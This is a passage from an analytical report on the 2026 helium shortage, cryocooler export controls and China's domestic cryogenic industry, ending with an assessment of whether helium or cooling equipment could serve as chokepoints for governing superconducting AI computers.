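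Each of these shortages ended when a large plant opened or restarted, or when an economic slump reduced demand, not because high prices drew much more helium out of existing plants. The industry has also never had much spare capacity outside the plants most likely to fail.

### The 2026 shortage

The year began with a helium surplus. Shah puts annual supply at about 184 million cubic meters and demand at about 170 million. In February, Qatar's energy minister said the country's helium output would rise by 115% as it expanded its LNG plants, according to Oil Review Middle East's *LNG2026 underlines pivotal role of LNG in the global economy*.

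The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. On March 2, after Iranian drone attacks, the state company QatarEnergy stopped producing LNG and associated products, including helium. Two days later it invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a supplier from delivering when events beyond its control prevent it (Fortune, 2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz. Aris (2026), in *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*, puts the helium loss at 5.2 million cubic meters, one month of Qatari output.

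The closure also trapped about 200 helium containers in the Middle East, by Shah's count. Gas companies needed them to move helium from elsewhere. Together, the containers could hold about 900 tonnes, or another month of Qatar's production.

On March 18 and 19, Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan again. They damaged two of its 14 LNG production lines (trains), according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy expects 3-5 years to repair LNG facilities after strikes* (2026). Those two made up about 17% of Qatar's export capacity.

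The shortage has lasted mainly because of the danger in the strait. QatarEnergy expected the damage to reduce its annual helium exports by only 14%, Fortune notes. That is about 9 million cubic meters, or 5% of world output, and less than the surplus before the war. The other 86% could return as soon as the undamaged trains could run and ships could leave safely. Shah considers this shortage more dangerous than earlier ones because repairs will take years, but those repairs hold back only the 14%.

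Russia was the obvious alternative because its Amur plant, designed for about 60 million cubic meters a year, was running well below capacity. But on April 14 Russia began requiring permits to export helium outside the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc of Russia and four other former Soviet countries. The requirement runs until the end of 2027. Shah says the controls are meant to protect supplies for military fiber-optic networks and drone production. The United States and the European Union had already banned imports of Russian helium, so the permits mainly affect buyers in Asia. Krugel says Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites have reduced supply further.

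Qatar's restart of LNG production stalled, although recovery had looked close by June. Reuters' *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month* (2026) quoted a source who expected the undamaged trains to reach full output within a month. CNN's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026) reported that Qatar's prime minister had told the *Financial Times* that normal production would return in a few weeks.

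On July 7, however, a Qatari LNG tanker was hit in the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar's next LNG shipment did not get through until the end of the month (Bloomberg, *Qatar sends first LNG shipment through Strait of Hormuz since tanker attack*, 2026).

Three days after the tanker attack, China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks in the Middle East to ease quickly. China imports most of its helium and produces less than 2% of the world's, so the ban did little to reduce other countries' supply. It mainly kept Chinese traders from reselling helium abroad at higher prices.

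The US Energy Department designated helium a critical material on October 23, according to Global News' *Helium designated a critical material in the U.S. amid global supply risk* (2026). The department's list covers materials that energy technology needs and whose supply is at high risk of disruption. The designation can help a project qualify for government support, but it doesn't restrict exports or create a stockpile. The United States remains the largest helium producer and has kept exporting.

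On the same day, Euronews' *US designates helium as critical material as Europe faces supply squeeze* (2026) still listed the Russian and Chinese curbs among the causes of Europe's difficulties.

### Where the recovery stands

Cabral (2026) reported on December 5, in *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*, that the damaged LNG trains should restart by mid-2029, near the early end of the original estimate of March 2029 to March 2031.

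The undamaged trains matter more for helium. About 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity was offline in September, according to *Qatar LNG won’t return to normal when Hormuz reopens, executives say* (Gnana, 2026). The missiles damaged the same share, so the rest was presumably able to run. But a month later, *Qatar LNG exports remain severely disrupted despite recovery in Gulf oil shipments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described exports as still badly affected.

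Helium production has partly resumed since the middle of the year, according to Cailian Press's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from October 19. The report gives no source or quantity, and its opening line describes the strait as still closed. Marketplace wrote on November 6 that the war had cut off about 30% of world supply and did not mention a restart. Some Qatari helium is probably reaching customers again, but much less than before the war. Karen Hui of the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada told Krugel in August that Qatar was unlikely to restart fully until it trusted that the strait was safe.

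If Qatar had shipped nothing from March through November, the world would have lost about 47 million cubic meters of helium, a quarter of a normal year's output. The earlier surplus would have covered about 10 million. Cailian Press reports that US exports have risen by 70% since the war began, which would add about 20 million over nine months, though some of this is the same surplus. US production changes little from year to year, so much of the increase must have come from storage caverns or been freed up by American customers using less. That would still leave a gap of at least 17 million cubic meters, to be met by drawing on stores elsewhere and by customers going without.

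### Spot and contract prices

Most helium is sold under multiyear contracts, and only a small part is sold on the spot market at the day's price. News reports about soaring prices usually refer to spot prices. These doubled in the first weeks of the Iran war, according to the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth, quoted by Zawya. By October they had tripled, CBS News reported in *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues, with spot prices tripling* (2026).

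| Price | Dollars per cubic meter of gas |
|---|---|
| US base price in 2025, before surcharges and transport | 12 |
| Trades in October 2026 | 22–43 |
| Previous peak | more than 72 |
| Liquid delivered to a US university, spring 2026 | more than 42 |
| Chinese-made gas in China, November 30, 2026 | 10–11 |
| Imported gas in China, November 30, 2026 | 13–14 |

Cailian Press puts the October price range for helium at $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet and the earlier peak at more than $2,000. Analysts told the outlet that prices could return to that peak if the disruption lasts.

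Contract prices have risen much less. Early in the war, Messer raised Northwestern University's price by about 14%, to more than $31.70 per liter of liquid, according to Physics Today's *Helium users brace as shortages begin* (2026). The university was already paying far more than the base price, because small deliveries of liquid are expensive. Customers face big increases when their supplier declares force majeure and they have to buy elsewhere. One laboratory in this position, at UConn Health in Connecticut, found another source and expected to pay double.

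The gas companies' accounts also suggest modest increases. Air Products (2026), a large US helium supplier, reported that its prices across all gases were 1% higher in April to June than a year earlier. This is weak evidence about helium, which brings in only a few percent of a typical gas company's revenue. If helium's share were 5%, a 20% increase in its price could account for the whole 1%, but a tripling of its average price would be possible only if other gases had become much cheaper.

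Prices in China were lower than in the October trades. The Chinese prices are for compressed gas in trailers of steel tubes, and the table converts them at 7 yuan to the dollar. Imported gas fell from 95–105 yuan per cubic meter in mid-October (the financial site CNFOL's *氦气：交投平平，价格弱势下挫*, 2026) to 90–95 yuan at the end of November. Chinese-made gas rose by 10 yuan in the second half of November, to 70–76 yuan, as inventories shrank and buyers returned (CNFOL's *氦气：氛围向好，价格小幅上行*, 2026). Much of the gap is probably because China can still buy helium from Russia and bans exports of its own.

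In a shortage, finding any supplier who will deliver to a new customer is a bigger obstacle to building a superconducting computer than the price of helium. Even at $43 per cubic meter, the 2 tonnes in a compact 10-kilowatt machine would cost about $500,000, a few percent of the price of its refrigeration plant.

### Who went short and who was protected

Gas companies ration helium when they cannot fill every order. Kornbluth told Physics Today that chip makers and medical imaging are at the top of the priority list, and that researchers and sellers of party balloons are near the bottom.

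Chip makers had the most to lose at the start. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix bought about 65% of their helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Shah. Yet Petroni and Orru found in June that none of the big manufacturers they covered had reduced production. These manufacturers had contracts with several suppliers, kept stocks on site, and could outbid almost any other buyer. Shah reports that the two Korean companies had about six months of inventory, and that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, recycles 80 to 90% of its helium.

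Six months of inventory would have run out in September. In November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis who follows the helium supply, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar Semiconductor, a smaller manufacturer in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries. So the shortage reached the chip industry but apparently did not stop production.

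Helium stored in caverns helped some suppliers keep serving their customers. Air Products told Petroni and Orru that its store at Beaumont let it keep supplying clients despite the losses from Qatar, and it sold more helium by volume in Asia from April to June than a year earlier. Linde described itself as largely insulated from the disruption, but evidently this meant it could supply the customers it prioritized, because it had also declared force majeure on the Athinoula A. Martinos Center for Biomedical Imaging in Boston and told the center it could not supply any liquid helium for the time being.

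The Martinos center expected to shut down a magnet used for imaging rodents if it could not find helium elsewhere. Hayes heard of other laboratories whose allotments had been cut in half. Yohei Miyanoiri of the University of Osaka said that research sites in Japan without equipment to reliquefy their helium increasingly had to shut down instruments. Researchers there moved their work to shared centers that recycle helium.

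Many other laboratories had had no trouble by late April, mostly because earlier shortages had led them to install recovery systems or switch to closed-cycle coolers. Some had also stocked up. Stuart Brown of the University of California, Los Angeles, said his department now buys a small fraction of the helium it bought five or ten years ago. But recovery equipment is too heavy for a telescope that hangs from a balloon, and vibration from closed-cycle coolers disturbs some microscopes.

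There have been no prominent reports of hospitals turning off MRI scanners, which is consistent with hospitals' high priority for helium and the 4 K coolers in most modern scanners. No cryogenic computing site has publicly reported stopping for lack of helium either. Most of these sites use sealed coolers that need almost no new gas, so a shortage of less than a year is weak evidence of how they would cope if they needed deliveries. Companies filling a large new plant for the first time would be much more vulnerable, since they would need tonnes of helium at once and have no history with suppliers.

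### New sources, by what they have delivered

High prices and repeated shortages have attracted many small companies to helium. Measured by output, they have changed little so far.

| Source | Delivered | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 81 million m³ in 2025, the same as in 2023, despite ten new operations in 2024 and 2025 | another plant in Wyoming |
| Canada | 6 million m³ in 2025, the same as in 2024 | the country's first liquefier, in Saskatchewan |
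| South Africa | less than 0.5 million m³ in 2025 | – |
| Russia | 18 million m³ in 2025, up by 1 million | Amur's designed capacity is about 60 million m³ |
| Qatar | 63 million m³ in 2025, before the war | an increase of 115%, announced before the war |
| Oman | none | 1,000 tonnes a year, or about 6 million m³ |

The new American operations in Colorado, Kansas, Montana, New Mexico and Texas have probably done little more than make up for declining output at older fields. But without them, US production might have fallen just before the world needed it.

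Canada has the strongest case for growth among the smaller producers, though its supporters sometimes overstate it. Krugel gives it one-fifth of the world's helium reserves, but by Goodin's figures it has 2 billion cubic meters, about 5% of the identified total. Canada has no plant that can liquefy helium, so producers truck their gas to the United States. North American Helium, one of the largest Canadian companies, wants to build a liquefier in southwestern Saskatchewan. The industry has asked the government for the same tax treatment as other critical minerals, and Hui suggests that Ottawa could also sign long-term purchase contracts to reduce the risk for investors.

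Avanti Helium, based in Calgary, is focusing on a field in Montana and has left its Alberta land idle because it can invest faster in the United States.

Algeria is Africa's only large producer. Its output has not grown, although its identified resources of 8.2 billion cubic meters are the largest outside the United States after Qatar's. South Africa began production in 2025. Explorers have promoted finds in Tanzania for years, but the country does not yet appear in Goodin's production figures.

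The largest planned addition to supply was an expansion in Qatar. It would have raised the country's output to about 135 million cubic meters a year, all produced on the same coast and shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. The expansion may still happen. It would make helium cheap again, but it would also make the next closure of the strait more disruptive.

Oman's proposal is much smaller, but its helium would not have to be shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Oman LNG wants to build a helium plant with the country's energy ministry at Sur, outside the strait, according to MEED's *Oman LNG announces helium project* (2026). The project was announced only on December 4, 2026, and such plants usually take several years to build.

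Extracting helium from air is more expensive, but almost any industrial country could do it. Air contains about 5 parts per million of helium and 18 of neon, and the two gases collect together when a plant separates air into oxygen and nitrogen. Goodin estimates world neon production at 800 million liters in 2025. At the natural ratio, about 230 million liters of helium came with it, or nearly 40 tonnes. That is only about 0.1% of world helium output, too little to help hospitals or chip factories but enough to fill almost 20 compact 10-kilowatt machines a year.

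## Export controls on 4 K coolers and China's replacements

Some governments restrict exports of 4 K coolers. In September 2024 the United States began to require export licenses for the more powerful pulse tubes and dilution refrigerators, and several partner countries adopted similar rules. The rules were aimed mainly at China's work on quantum computers. A company could build a superconducting digital computer without any of the coolers they cover, and Chinese companies now make versions of most of the equipment it would need.

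### The US rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) took effect on September 6, 2024. The bureau belongs to the US Commerce Department and licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its new entry for coolers, numbered 3A904, covers:

- systems rated to remove at least 600 microwatts at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours
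- two-stage pulse tube coolers rated to stay below 4 K and to remove at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 K

Only a dilution refrigerator of the size used for larger quantum processors would normally meet the 0.1 K threshold. Superconducting logic does not need one, but it could use the pulse tubes.

The bureau based the cooling threshold for complete systems on what companies already sold. It reasoned that laboratories tend to use the weakest systems for basic research and the strongest ones to develop larger quantum computers, though it conceded that the distinction "is not clear-cut". The wording of 3A904 was still the same in the August 12, 2026 version of eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*.

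Exporters need a license for every destination, whatever the cooler's price. By default, the bureau approves exports to a group of mostly US allies and denies them to China, Russia and other countries it considers security risks. It decides the remaining applications case by case.

Shipments to a partner country need no license application if that country has adopted equivalent controls on the same item. This exemption is called License Exception IEC, for "implemented export controls". It could let Bluefors ship a pulse tube from its factory in New York to its headquarters in Finland, if Finland qualifies.

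The rule is much looser about know-how. The technology for making these coolers also needs a license, and showing it to a Chinese citizen inside the United States normally counts as an export. But the bureau granted a general license for quantum technology, so American employers can share it with Chinese staff if they report this every year. More than half of US degrees in the field go to temporary residents, and the bureau thought requiring individual licenses would be "devastating" to progress. Sending the designs to China would still require a license, but engineers who return there take their experience with them.

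### The partner countries' rules

Export controls of this kind usually follow a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that decides by consensus. Russia is a member and can block new entries, so the United States and its partners adopted their own controls in parallel. Marin Ivezic, a consultant on quantum technology, reports in *China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2026) that France introduced controls in February 2024, the United Kingdom in April, Japan and Canada by the middle of that year, and the European Union by September 2025.

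The thresholds should be nearly the same in countries that qualify for the US exemption, because the bureau requires "equivalent technical parameters". The analyst Elias Huber reports in RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China's Quantum Supply Chain* (2025) that the United Kingdom qualifies in every category, and he describes the Japanese and Canadian controls as similar. The EU has a common list, but each member state licenses its own exporters, so two members could treat the same Chinese customer differently.

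Japan's rule matters most for 4 K coolers because Sumitomo makes its coolers in Japan. If the Japanese entry follows the American wording, Sumitomo needs a license to export its 1.5-watt pulse tube but not its 2-watt Gifford-McMahon cooler.

Huber writes that China's own restrictions on quantum exports are mostly license requirements for quantum cryptography and cryogenic components.

### Coolers and plants that the US entry leaves out

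The entry names only one type of 4 K cooler, and it is the type that uses the most electricity per watt of cooling.

| Equipment | Cooling at about 4 K | Covered by 3A904? |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller Sumitomo pulse tube | 0.9–1.0 W | no, too weak |
| Sumitomo RP-182B2S pulse tube | 1.5 W | yes |
| Bluefors PT420 and PT425 pulse tubes | 2 W and 2.7 W | yes |
| Sumitomo RDE-418D4 | 2 W | no, Gifford-McMahon |
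| Sumitomo RJT-100 | 9 W | no, Gifford-McMahon with a Joule-Thomson stage |
| Air Liquide HELIAL plants | 100 W–1 kW | no |
| Plants of the LHC's size | about 18 kW | no |

A buyer with a 10-watt board could therefore use two RJT-100s, five RDE-418D4s or about ten of the smaller pulse tubes. Sumitomo's prototype hybrid uses a pulse tube as its pre-cooler, and that pulse tube might need a license even though the entry does not mention hybrids.

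The omission makes sense for a rule about quantum computers. Their builders generally prefer pulse tubes because qubits are sensitive to vibration. Hospitals use thousands of Gifford-McMahon coolers, and requiring licenses for them would have burdened the MRI industry for little benefit.

Large helium refrigerators appear in an older entry, 1B231, meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. According to a Department of Energy guide, it covers hydrogen or helium refrigeration units for tritium plants that cool to 23 K or below and remove more than 150 watts. These plants separate hydrogen isotopes by distillation at about 20 K. A refrigerator for a 1-kilowatt computer would meet both the temperature and power criteria, but the entry does not apply to data centers. An exporter would mainly need to make sure that the data center was the real customer.

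European law has the same tritium entry, because the entry comes from a list that nuclear suppliers agreed on internationally. The European entry matters more than the American one, since Linde and Air Liquide build their plants in Europe.

Export controls on particular uses can cover equipment that is not on any control list. A US rule from October 2022 requires a license for any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. The rule defines a supercomputer by its speed in 64-bit or 32-bit arithmetic. imec quotes speeds only for numbers shorter than 32 bits, so it is unclear whether its machine would count. A cooler made in Japan with few American parts would usually be outside this rule.

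### Controls on the circuits themselves

Export controls are tighter on superconducting chips than on the machines that cool them. Entry 3A001.d.1 in the eCFR covers digital circuits with superconducting gates if each gate's delay multiplied by its power (roughly the energy it uses per operation) is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules.

Almost any superconducting logic would fall under this entry. A gate with ten of imec's junctions would use about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, 50,000 times below the limit. A gate with ten devices like those in the older niobium circuit would still be several thousand times below it. Because the entry comes from the Wassenaar list, most countries that could make such chips already control them, and exports to China generally need a license.

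A finished AI processor would probably also fall under entry 3A090, which the United States wrote for chips like Nvidia's. The entry applies to any integrated circuit with a digital processing unit and a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. This figure is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. imec's planned processor, with 2.45 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, would score 2,450 × 16 = 39,200, about eight times the threshold. If US rules applied to it, exporting it anywhere would require a license, with some exceptions.

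The September 2024 rule added two more entries that could affect a superconducting computer. One covers conventional silicon circuits designed to run at 4.5 K or below, such as amplifiers or interface chips that sit next to the superconducting processor. It does not cover memory designed for 77 K. The other entry covers certain machines for testing wafers at cryogenic temperatures. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote it with qubits in mind but noted that developers of other cryogenic electronics could also use these machines.

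### Pengli and the Entity List

The United States also restricts exports by customer. Supplying a company on its Entity List requires a license for essentially any item under US jurisdiction, including coolers that would otherwise need none, and the Bureau of Industry and Security usually refuses to grant one. The bureau's *Additions of Entities to the Entity List* (2024) added 37 Chinese organizations on May 9, 2024, 22 of them for quantum technology.

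One of the 22 was the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, which leads much of China's work on superconducting digital circuits. The listing is a bigger obstacle for the institute than 3A904, because it also covers American Gifford-McMahon coolers, test equipment and spare parts. The listing does not stop the institute from buying a Chinese cooler, or a Japanese one with little American content.

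Another was CSIC Pride (Nanjing) Cryogenic Technology, almost certainly the English name of CSSC Pengli, a Nanjing cooler maker. Its parent is the state-owned China State Shipbuilding Corporation. The bureau accused the company of acquiring American items for China's quantum program and of being involved in shipping controlled goods to Russia.

Pengli makes the kind of cooler that 3A904 does not cover. Ivezic reports that the company started with Gifford-McMahon coolers for MRI and was the second, after Sumitomo, to mass-produce them with its own technology. It has since moved into complete dilution refrigerators. Pengli makes about 1,000 Gifford-McMahon coolers a year, around a fifth of the roughly 5,000 new coolers that MRI needs annually. An order of 500 for superconducting computers would take half of Pengli's annual output.

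Ivezic reports that Pengli founder Chen Jie called the Entity List the "Honor Roll" in an interview and said orders were flooding in because Chinese customers could no longer buy American cryogenic equipment. Ivezic dates the interview to June 2023 and says the company had just been listed. The official listing notice is from May 2024, so the interview probably took place in June 2024.

Chen's account fits the idea that the restrictions helped Chinese suppliers, but it is weak evidence. He had good reason to sound positive about the listing, and there are no public order figures from before and after it. He also said that Pengli's parent group approved a project on refrigeration for quantum computing in 2018, about six years before the listing.

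### Dilution refrigerators and pulse tubes from China

Chinese companies have entered the dilution refrigerator market quickly. Ivezic counts no domestic makers in 2021 and at least ten by 2024–2025. The table gives published ratings for models from some of these makers, with two European models for comparison.

| Refrigerator | Cooling at about 0.1 K | Lowest temperature | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
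| QuantumCTek ez-Q Fridge | 450 µW | about 10 mK | deliveries from mid-2023 |
| Hefei Zhileng ZL-DR400 | – | 7.45 mK | company founded in May 2023 |
| Origin Quantum SL1000 | 1,000 µW | – | production line running in June 2024 |
| CASQI research system | 2,000 µW | 6.6 mK | paper in December 2025 |
| Bluefors XLD1000sl | more than 1,000 µW | – | established product |
| Oxford Instruments Proteox | more than 850 µW | – | established product |

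CASQI, a spin-off from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reached its high figure by combining two pulse tubes with four dilution units, so the figure is not directly comparable with those of the commercial models. Zhileng says it can make 60 refrigerators a year, which would be a lot for such a young company. Liangyi, another maker, had revenue of 74 million yuan (about $10 million) in 2024, up 177% from 2023.

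Ivezic suggests that QuantumCTek may have chosen 450 microwatts to stay below the US threshold of 600. That seems unlikely, because QuantumCTek was delivering these machines more than a year before the US rule appeared, and the rule restricts sales to China, not sales between Chinese companies.

The pulse tubes inside dilution refrigerators matter more for superconducting logic than the refrigerators themselves. Ivezic considers pulse tubes one of China's most serious remaining weaknesses, because Cryomech and Sumitomo dominate the market and the Chinese maker he names falls short of the required performance. If he were right, ten Chinese companies could be assembling refrigerators around a part they all had to import.

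A Chinese group has since built such a part. *基于脉管制冷机预冷的 1 K大冷量低温系统* (Liu, Zha and colleagues, 2025) describes a pulse tube made entirely with Chinese components. It reached 2.14 K and removed 1.5 watts at 4.2 K while removing 45 watts at 45 K. The 1.5 watts equals both the American threshold and the rating of Sumitomo's RP-182B2S. The researchers then used the pulse tube to pre-cool a second system, which reached 1.1 K and removed 100 milliwatts at 1.6 K.

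They submitted the paper in February 2025, five months after the US rule, so they must have started well before it. Some of them work at both a research institute and a Shenzhen company, which suggests that they intend to sell the cooler. They have built one working unit and would still need to do much more to produce hundreds of reliable ones. But Liu and colleagues note that most Chinese 1 K systems use Gifford-McMahon coolers for pre-cooling, so Chinese laboratories could work around the shortage of pulse tubes, though with more vibration.

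China also has some experience with hybrid coolers. A staff profile from UCAS, the university of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, credits Dang Haizheng's group in Shanghai with a combined pulse tube and Joule-Thomson cooler that reached 1.36 K and cooled a superconducting photon detector. Such detectors give off very little heat, so this is poor evidence that China could quickly copy the 9-watt RJT-100. Pengli's ordinary coolers could do the RJT-100's job with more electricity.

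### China's large helium plants

A machine of 1 kilowatt or more would need a refrigeration plant, and China has made progress on these too. Gao Jinlin of Fullcryo, a Beijing company with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, reviewed Chinese plants in a November 2025 presentation, *近年国内低温装置的进展*.

| Capacity | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| hundreds of watts at 4.5 K | standard product range |
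| 500 W at 2 K (2,500 W at 4.5 K) | passed a formal technical review |
| 4,000 W at 4.5 K | running, for isotope research |
| 18,000 W at 4.5 K | in development and commissioning |

The 4-kilowatt plant could cool four of imec's shoebox-sized stacks. The largest plant is not yet working, but it has the same nominal capacity as an LHC plant and could cool a 10-kilowatt data center with plenty to spare.

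Gao says the plants match international standards, that their core equipment no longer depends on foreign suppliers, and that they are cheap and quick to deliver. He was promoting his own company and gave no efficiency figures to support the comparison. If a Chinese plant used 400 watts of electricity per watt of cooling instead of CERN's 220 to 235, a machine that needs 10 kilowatts of cooling would use almost 2 megawatts more power, which would raise the owner's electricity bill but would not prevent the machine from running.

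If Gao is right about the core equipment, China now makes its own cold turbines, and a Chinese computing company would not need Linde or Air Liquide. A foreign company that the Europeans had refused could also try to buy from China, if the Chinese government agreed.

Apart from the isotope research, little is public about who has bought these plants. In *国产低温制冷机的应用*, Wang Guanghai, also of Fullcryo, lists intended uses including particle accelerators, fusion, magnetic levitation, hydrogen liquefaction and helium recovery. Most customers in these fields are state laboratories and state-owned companies, which can accept an unproven plant more easily than a commercial data center can.

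### Did the controls speed up Chinese substitution?

In his RUSI article, Huber argues that the controls slow Chinese quantum research for a while but "turbocharge" a domestic supply chain that will outlast the delay. New Chinese suppliers used to have trouble mainly with finding customers, because no laboratory wanted to risk an experiment on an untested refrigerator when it could buy one from Bluefors. Once the foreign product became hard to get, laboratories had to buy Chinese equipment and had good reason to help the suppliers fix its faults.

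*Technology Controls to Contain China's Quantum Ambitions Are Here* (Huber, 2024), written before the September rule, makes this case at greater length. It describes a Chinese company that switched to making amplifiers and offered research groups discounted samples. The groups had no foreign alternative, so they used the samples and reported back. A researcher in China told Huber that most quantum components would take "a couple of smart PhDs and a few years" to replace, unlike the most advanced chip-making machines. Huber expected broad controls to stop working within about a decade.

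The clearest evidence for this mechanism is Scikro, a company in Hong Kong and Shanghai. According to Ivezic, it distributed imported Bluefors refrigerators until the restrictions forced it to turn to domestic ones. The United States then put Scikro on the Entity List in March 2025. Liangyi's jump in revenue also fits, although demand for dilution refrigerators was growing in other countries too.

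Chinese state support may also explain the country's replacements, and much of that support predates the export controls. China's 2021 five-year plan made quantum computing a priority for national research projects, according to CSIS's *Understanding China's Quest for Quantum Advancement*. Vacree, a cryogenics company in Anhui province, had a state-funded project from 2015 to 2019 to replace imported cryopumps, according to its *万瑞与低温* (2022). Vacree and its partners report almost ten years of joint work on cryogenic equipment in a prize nomination from about 2022, *安徽省科学技术奖申报项目公示*.

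The same documents make it hard to separate the two explanations. Vacree's slides present the cryopump as a way around a Western blockade on large pumps, and the prize nomination cites foreign embargoes as a reason for the work. So the state funded the work partly to protect itself against controls it already faced or expected. Huber himself accepts that years of government support, along with American warnings from 2018 onward, laid the foundations for the supply chain.

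3A904 does not cover large helium plants, and the older entry covers only those for tritium, but China developed its own anyway. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Achieves Major Breakthroughs in Cryogenic Refrigeration Technology* (2024) announced the results in April, five months before the US rule, so a control on these plants was evidently not necessary for China to build them.

The dates for dilution refrigerators also fit poorly with a simple version of Huber's argument. The Quantum Insider's *China Can Now Domestically Produce Critical Quantum Computer Component* (2024) reports that mass production of the ez-Q Fridge began in early 2024. The Entity List could have contributed, since the United States listed QuantumCTek in November 2021, about 20 months before deliveries started. But Origin Quantum's production line was running a month after its own listing, too soon for the listing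 to have caused it. New makers also appear where there are no restrictions, as ULVAC did in Japan.

State funding probably explains why Chinese coolers exist, and the export controls help explain why Chinese customers bought them so soon. Ivezic goes too far in crediting the American bureau more than any Chinese plan or fund, because by his own account Pengli's project started in 2018, before the controls.

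The United States might still consider the controls worthwhile if they bought time. They caused trouble at first. Chinese physicists told Peng, a reporter for the *South China Morning Post*, in May 2024 that the new restrictions were "unprecedented" and would have a "far-reaching impact" on quantum research. Huber also expected serious disruption in the short term. The delay is hard to estimate because nobody knows what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited access to Bluefors machines. For the refrigerators alone, two or three years seems a reasonable guess, based on the time between the first listings in 2021 and the 1,000-microwatt model in 2024.

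That much delay could be valuable to a government that was ahead and used the time well. The same benefit does not apply to superconducting digital computers, because no such computer is currently being delayed by the lack of a cooler. Chinese cooler makers are gaining experience, and will have several more years of it by the time anyone needs to cool a full-size superconducting processor.

### Reliability

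Little public evidence shows how reliable the Chinese coolers are. Ivezic found no vibration data from any Chinese maker of dilution refrigerators and essentially no reliability data. The Chinese machines have run for two or three years at most, while European ones have run for a decade or more. Many of the published temperatures are for a refrigerator with nothing attached, and hundreds of cables and a working processor would warm it.

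Pengli's Gifford-McMahon coolers should be the best tested. The company makes about 1,000 a year, mostly for medical customers who care about uptime and would have noticed serious faults. The company does not seem to have published failure rates or service intervals, so a buyer would have to ask hospitals or run its own tests.

Vacree's customers are a less direct sign of quality. The company lists the FAIR accelerator in Germany, the Institut Laue-Langevin in France and FRIB in Michigan among the users of its custom cryogenic equipment, and all three could have bought from established Western suppliers. But they ordered vacuum and cryogenic systems rather than complete 4.5 K plants.

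Fullcryo's 4-kilowatt plant is running, but there are no public figures for how often it stops. The 18-kilowatt plant was still in commissioning in November 2025 and has almost no operating record.

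## Whether coolers or helium could be used to limit superconducting computing

Large refrigeration plants come closest to being a chokepoint. Two European companies build nearly all of them outside China, and a government could block a sale to one buyer while hardly affecting anyone else. Helium has no substitute, but a superconducting computer needs so little that a determined owner could almost always find enough. Small coolers are hard to restrict because hospitals have tens of thousands of them, and manufacturers can stockpile the rare earths they contain.

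### What makes a good chokepoint

In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how governments turn trade links into tools of coercion. International networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where everyone else already is. Their main example is SWIFT, a messaging service in Belgium that about 11,000 banks use to arrange payments. A government with legal authority over a hub can cut off a rival and watch what passes through, which they call the chokepoint effect and the panopticon effect, respectively.

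Besides authority over the hub, the government needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies involved. If the hubs are in several countries, those countries have to act together. Oil is a poor tool of this kind, they argue, because it has so many suppliers that no single point gives control of the supply.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control AI chips because large clusters are easy to detect, suppliers can refuse buyers, the chips are easy to count, and a few companies dominate production. They also warn that controls can harm bystanders and push buyers to find ways around them.

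These two works suggest six criteria for judging coolers and helium:

- how few companies and countries make the input
- how hard it is to replace
- whether suppliers can exclude one buyer without others reselling to it
- whether outsiders can detect who has it
- how soon a refusal takes effect
- how much harm a refusal does to other users

Researchers have hardly applied such criteria to hardware other than GPUs (the chips that run most AI) and similar accelerators. Sastry and colleagues discuss alternative hardware in a footnote, where they call quantum computing distant and poorly suited to training AI, brain-inspired chips useful mainly for running trained models, and optical computing mostly speculative. The footnote does not mention superconducting logic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware but does not systematically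 cover unconventional chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) leaves out even ordinary processors and gaming GPUs.

Some proposed limits would also apply to superconducting computers. One plan that Koopmanschap and Barten review would forbid systems faster than 10¹⁹ operations per second, and imec's shoebox-sized stack would run at twice that speed. The usual ways to enforce such a limit are to trace GPUs from the factory and to look for buildings that use a lot of power, but the stack would contain no GPUs and would use only about 500 kilowatts.

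### How coolers, materials, plants and helium compare

The times in this table are rough estimates for a buyer that has not yet built its machine.

| | Small 4 K coolers | Regenerator materials | Large plants | Helium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Sumitomo probably makes well over half | China has about 90% of rare earth refining | two builders outside China | US and Qatar produce three-quarters |
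| Substitutes | Chinese or used coolers | stockpiles, lead, perhaps iron compounds | Chinese plants, or the buyer's own design | none at 4 K |
| Excluding one buyer | hard | hard once the beads are in a cooler | easy, since plants are built to order | very hard |
| Detectability | low | very low | high when ordered, lower later | low for one machine |
| Likely delay | weeks to months | little, if makers have stocks | one to five years | weeks to months |
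| Harm to others | high | moderate to high | low | very high |
| Who could act | Japan and the US, with the EU | China | France and Switzerland | US and Qatar, or governments of the big gas companies |

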